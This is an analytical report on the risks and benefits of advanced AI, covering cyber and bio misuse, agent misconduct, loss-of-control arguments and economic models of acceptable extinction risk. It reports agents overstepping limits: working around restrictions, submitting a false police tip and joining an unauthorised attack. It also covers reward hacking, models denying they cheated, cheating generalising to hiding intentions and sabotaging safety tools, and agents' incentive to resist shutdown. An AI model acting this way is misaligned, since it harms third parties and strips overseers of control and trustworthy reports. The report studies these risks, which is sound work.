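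Progress has been fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Newer models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the harder "Elite" category.

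Criminals are already using agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combine hacking software, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

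Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Both reports can be true, because criminals may use AI for more of their attacks before the total number of attacks grows much.

Agents could increase that total by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a break-in earns a criminal $20,000, and one attempt in 50 works. If each attempt takes $3,000 worth of a skilled person's time, a success costs $150,000, and the criminal loses money. At $168 per attempt, a success costs $8,400, and the criminal makes a profit. Small firms that weren't worth an expert's time then become worthwhile targets.

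Defenders can also use cheap AI agents to look for flaws, but they have to repair those flaws without interrupting the business. A criminal loses little if an agent crashes someone else's server, but a hospital whose defensive agent crashes its own may lose access to patients' records. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

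The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, which is well within the margin of error. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, and several generations of more capable models have followed.

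Developers try to prevent this kind of misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests. The security company Gray Swan tests these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that jailbreaks got past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards in 2.9% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in 24 tries. A single answer is far from a working weapon. A company can also suspend an account that keeps trying, but not when the attacker runs the model on their own computer.

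### Agents that overstep or cheat

Agents can also do harm when their users have ordinary aims. An agent that can fill in forms for its user can send false information to a stranger's website. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

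In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

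Such incidents show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases in which Claude models reached real systems. All four happened in one outside partner's tests, which were mistakenly connected to the internet. The rate is less than one case per 100 million transcripts, but most transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, and a search can miss incidents that nobody thought to look for.

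Gray Swan's test of reward hacking gives a better idea of what agents do when they can cheat. It has 25 scenarios, which researchers run several times for each model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

In the results that Gray Swan published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 25 scenarios, a gap of a few points could depend on which ones Gray Swan chose, but the 62-point gap between Astra and Flash could not. The low rates of some very capable models suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating without giving up capability.

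Low rates of cheating still add up when agents do many tasks. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if each task is independent. The real chance is probably lower, because many everyday tasks have no easy way to cheat.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In July, AISI found that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

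Cheating can also spread when agents share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that catches one bad solution may therefore also need to delete it from the records that other agents read.

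Users report a wide range of misconduct by AI agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports. An AI classifier sorted them by type and severity, rating about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went smoothly, so these figures don't show how often agents misbehave.

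### The argument that people could lose control

Cheating is also the starting point for a more serious worry. In reinforcement learning, a cheat that fools the grader earns the same reward as useful work. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and graders catch a cheat with probability c and deduct k points for it. Cheating then earns more on average if

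1 − c × (1 + k) > p

Suppose an agent's honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, an undetected cheat earns the same reward as a success, and a detected cheat loses that amount. Training then encourages cheating whenever graders catch fewer than 35% of cheats. If graders catch more than that, training encourages honesty overall but still rewards the kinds of cheating they can't recognise. Such cheating gets harder to avoid rewarding as agents take on work too complex for people or other AI models to check.

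A model that learns to cheat may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding exercises, where it learned to use those methods. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

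The study is experimental evidence that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to misbehave in other situations, but Anthropic had made the cheats unusually easy to find. Anthropic also found a partial remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises. The model still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. What a model learns from cheating apparently depends partly on whether the cheating breaks a rule.

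Misconduct becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable and autonomous. If the chance of serious misconduct per hour halves but agents work ten times as many hours, the number of incidents rises fivefold. Companies may also give more capable agents more access, so each incident could do more damage. These agents would be better at hiding mistakes too.

An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, because either could stop it from pursuing that goal. It would also have a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence. This could be dangerous even if the agent didn't hate people. If many such agents came to run important systems and cooperated with each other, people might find out too late to stop them.

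Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning deserves attention because he knows these training methods well, but it is a judgement, and no experiment can currently measure the probability of a takeover.

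One counterargument is that newer models have often behaved better as they became more capable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers don't want agents that cheat, so companies have a commercial reason to keep reducing misconduct. But part of the improvement may not be real, because models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its results show. Training against visible misconduct could also leave misconduct that monitors miss.

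Sceptics can also point out that cheating on a test is very different from seeking power. Anthropic reviewed several incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. It found that the models had kept trying to solve the assigned exercises, had never tried to hide the evidence and had sometimes tried to stop. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face fits the sceptics' argument less well. About 700 OpenAI agents took part without authorisation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were still trying to do well on a test, but they cooperated on a large scale to get around it.

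The best objection to Christiano's timing may be that a takeover would require agents to carry out a long, secret plan against opposition from people and other AI systems, while depending on power stations and chip factories that people operate. Today's agents still fail at open-ended research and most freelance projects, which is a good reason to doubt that they could take over. It is a weaker reason to doubt that agents could do so in the next three years if AI speeds up its own development. The first dangerous agents also wouldn't need to be good at everything, since they could pay people to help or deceive them into helping.

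### When institutions no longer need people's work

Agents that obey every instruction could be dangerous too, because they could help a small group take and keep power. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people, some of whom may refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A future leader with obedient agents running police, surveillance and weapons would need the cooperation of far fewer people. A company that controlled the most capable agents might also gain influence over a government that relied on them.

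*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if nobody planned it. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because of deliberate controls, such as elections and laws, and partly because they depend on people's work. Workers can strike or resign, a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and an army needs soldiers. If AI did nearly all the work, these pressures would weaken.

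The change could happen through many reasonable decisions. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that lets agents decide faster. A ministry may let agents draft its rules because they do it well, until few officials understand the rules. Kulveit and colleagues also think the losses could reinforce each other. As the owners of AI gained a larger share of income, they could spend more on lobbying and media, which would help them block laws to share it. Voters might still have elections but find it increasingly hard to get anything from them.

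Pensioners are a good test of this argument, since most no longer work but few are powerless. In Britain, for example, the "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by 2.5% or by the growth in prices or earnings, whichever is highest. Pensioners vote in large numbers, own property and have legal rights to their pensions. So people can keep a lot of influence without being economically useful, at least in a well-established democracy.

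But pensioners live alongside younger workers, whose taxes fund many pensions. These workers have reasons to be generous, because their parents are old and they expect to be old themselves. The officials and police who would enforce a very harsh policy also have parents. If nobody's work mattered, pensioners would lose these allies' economic power as well as their own, and everyone would rely on votes and property rights.

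Countries rich in natural resources come closer to that situation, because a government can fund itself from oil or diamonds instead of taxing its citizens' work. Political scientists disagree about whether this undermines democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect.

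Norway and Botswana show that democracy can survive resource wealth. Norway had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil in the 1960s, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Botswana has held regular elections since it became independent in 1966, although diamonds make up most of its exports. In 2024, its voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and the party gave up power peacefully.

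These cases count against the idea that governments inevitably stop serving people whose taxes they don't need. They are weaker evidence about an economy run by AI, because both countries still need people as teachers, officials and soldiers, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry. No government has yet been able to manage with almost no human help, so even the best historical comparisons test only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

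## How have the benefits been weighed against the risks?

People who weigh AI's benefits against the risk of disaster can reach opposite conclusions even when they agree about what AI could do. Under a formal model, a one-in-three chance of human extinction can be worth accepting, or a one-in-20 chance can be too high, depending on the value assigned to extra income, longer lives and future generations. Practical proposals range from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) soon to banning it. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the US government has so far preferred voluntary promises from AI companies.

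### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones treats the decision as a gamble. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a share g, but also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. A typical US estimate puts a year of life at $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI made consumption grow by 10% a year, an extinction risk of up to 10 ÷ 6 = 1.7% a year would be acceptable. If it added only 1.5 percentage points, roughly what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected from rapid progress, the limit would be 0.25%.

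The limit falls as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. How fast it falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, even infinite income would then make an average American only a sixth better off.

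Society should stop using the AI once v reaches g ÷ δ, which is 10 if growth is 10% and the annual risk is 1%. When γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level.

| Best choice at a 1% annual risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
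|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Rise in consumption | 55-fold | 57% |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

If the annual risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations. Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so the model can't determine what a government should do, but it shows which disagreements matter.

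It also suggests that poor people would accept more risk than rich people. With γ at 2 and growth at 10%, someone who consumes half the US average would accept an annual risk of 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble. If it succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and the death rate may also fall by half. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

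| What success brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

When γ is 2, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth, because extra income can raise well-being only up to a limit. That limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, which can be compared directly with the years lost to extinction.

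Jones assumes a death rate of 1% a year and gives each future year 1% less weight than the one before, so the value of future years falls by 2% a year in total. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times as valuable. A 75% chance of something 1.33 times as good is worth the same as what people already have, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25%. But in this model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, far beyond anything AI-designed drugs have achieved.

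The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Jones's estimates use a value of $10 million per life. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US produces per person in a year. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and corrected code later showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

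### Bostrom's case that delay costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about superintelligence, now stresses the harm of waiting for it while about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

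(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Almost all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A third option, besides launching now or never, is to wait, because safety research could lower the risk over time. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so the average person's chance of one also falls by about two points. The gain and the loss are about equal from the start, so the best delay is only eight months. The table gives Bostrom's results for other cases, all without discounting the future.

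| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These results depend on how much people value the distant future. If the risk is 50% and safety never improves, the best choice without discounting is to launch immediately, but with a discount rate of 3% a year it is never to launch. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times.

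Bostrom expects safety research to make its fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The length of the pause should depend on the test results, which only works if the people in charge are willing to hold back deployment when the results are bad.

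### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's analysis counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, the main danger of waiting is that some other disaster might end humanity in the meantime, rather than that individuals will die, since others will be born. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the risk of such a disaster.

If the same 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, a delay of about 29 years gives humanity the best chance of surviving. By then the AI risk is below 1%. The best delay for people alive today was eight months.

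A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the paper's view right overall, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. Another reader defended the view as close to how people behave, since they spend far more on their living relatives than on distant descendants. That may be true, but most people who care more about their living relatives would still be horrified by the end of humanity.

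In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. The acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer as well. However, this assumes that people who refuse the risk never get the longer lives. If they could have them 30 years later at a much lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing from the delay.

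Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would find the risk of extinction much worse, because nobody would be left to recover.

Another objection is that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Häggström raises this in *Full speed ahead!* and argues that a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but a plausible one, and a calculation of life expectancy can't show that people are wrong to refuse.

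### Uncertain probabilities

Both models depend on the probability of extinction, which nobody can estimate reliably. This makes testing more valuable. Suppose the risk is either 2% or 60%, with equal odds. The average is 31%, just above the 29% limit in the version of Jones's model with longer lives, so society should not go ahead. But if a year of tests could reveal the true figure, society could go ahead if it was 2% and stop if it was 60%. The tests would have to be reliable even when AI systems detect signs that they are being tested.

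Uncertainty also gives too much power to optimists. If five companies make honest but different estimates of the risk and any of them can launch, the one with the lowest estimate decides for everyone. Binder adds that selfish developers can be expected to accept bigger risks than would be good for humanity, so safer methods could encourage some of them to launch sooner.

### Speed or delay

The best argument for building quickly is that people who are old or ill now can't wait. Poor people also have more to gain and less to lose. Supporters add that if careful developers stop, less careful ones may take the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage. But every competitor can use this argument about rivals, so it could lead all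 of them to take a risk that none would choose alone. The argument that speed would save lives also depends on treatments arriving soon after superintelligence, and clinical trials and manufacturing could add years.

The best argument for slowing down is that extinction is permanent, while most benefits would still be available later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a global ban on it. Others want a slower pace. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of AI companies have called for this so that regulation can catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in September.

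A badly designed pause could increase the danger. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret or military projects, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause on training, the first models trained afterwards could make a much bigger and less predictable advance over earlier ones.

The leading developer could avoid many of these problems by using its lead to do extra safety work, but leads are now only a few months long. An international agreement could last longer, though it would need inspections, for example to confirm that the largest data centres in the US and China were idle. A strong enforcement system could give governments dangerous new powers.

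### Beneficial and defensive uses first

A third approach is to speed up the uses of AI that help most and endanger people least, and delay the rest. This is attractive because the largest benefits in Jones's model are medical, and many medical uses don't need an agent that can act freely. For example, people used specialised programs to design the lung drug rentosertib, and the AI tool in Nairobi's clinics only gave advice.

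If narrower systems could halve the death rate without risking extinction, the only added benefit of general AI would be extra income. In Jones's formula, with γ at 2, this assumption lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 29% to about 4%. Bostrom similarly argues that if ordinary progress were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, people would lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than by waiting ten years at today's death rates.

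How much autonomy other benefits require varies a lot:

- In mathematics, an AI system may need to work alone for days, but a computer can check its proof. It doesn't need access to the internet, a bank account or a laboratory.
- In office work, supervised agents can already save time, though people's checking limits the gain.
- Explosive economic growth would need agents that do nearly all work, including research.
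- Amodei's compressed century of medical progress also depends on AI that directs its own research. Narrower systems might bring many of the same cures, but probably later.

So extremely fast income growth, the benefit that most clearly depends on autonomy, is worth the least when γ is 2. This is a good reason to try supervised systems first, though doing so wouldn't help patients who would die before the slower cures arrived.

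The main difficulty is separating the beneficial uses from the harmful ones. A general model can be cheaper and more capable than several specialised models, so companies have a strong reason to build it. Attackers can also use defensive skills. A developer could give hospitals and software makers early access to a model that finds security flaws, but this helps only if they repair the flaws before attackers get a similar model.

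### Making society more resilient

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence. It includes better computer security, faster detection of disease outbreaks and backup systems for hospitals. The best argument for it is that it helps whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2077, and whether the danger comes from a criminal, a faulty agent or something unrelated to AI. It also protects people from models that anyone can download, which no company can recall.

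Resilience works less well against agents that could outthink the people defending against them. Some measures would also take years to put in place, which is a problem if the forecasts for 2027 are right. But unlike a pause, resilience doesn't require rival countries to cooperate, and most of the spending would still be useful if the worst fears about AI turned out to be wrong.

### What the public and the US government have chosen

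In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The poll covered 2,140 adults, and its margin of error of 2.9 percentage points is too small to account for the overall majority.

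About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These answers don't show how much people would give up for safety. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still oppose a pause that delayed a cancer treatment by five years. The poll also doesn't measure opinion in the rest of the world, whose people would share the risk.

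The White House has chosen voluntary oversight. In late September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

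The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

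That is a sensible target, given the agents that have already reached real systems during tests. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies can also hire auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair, because an auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. None of the published deadlines limits the pace of development or sets a level of risk at which a company would have to stop.
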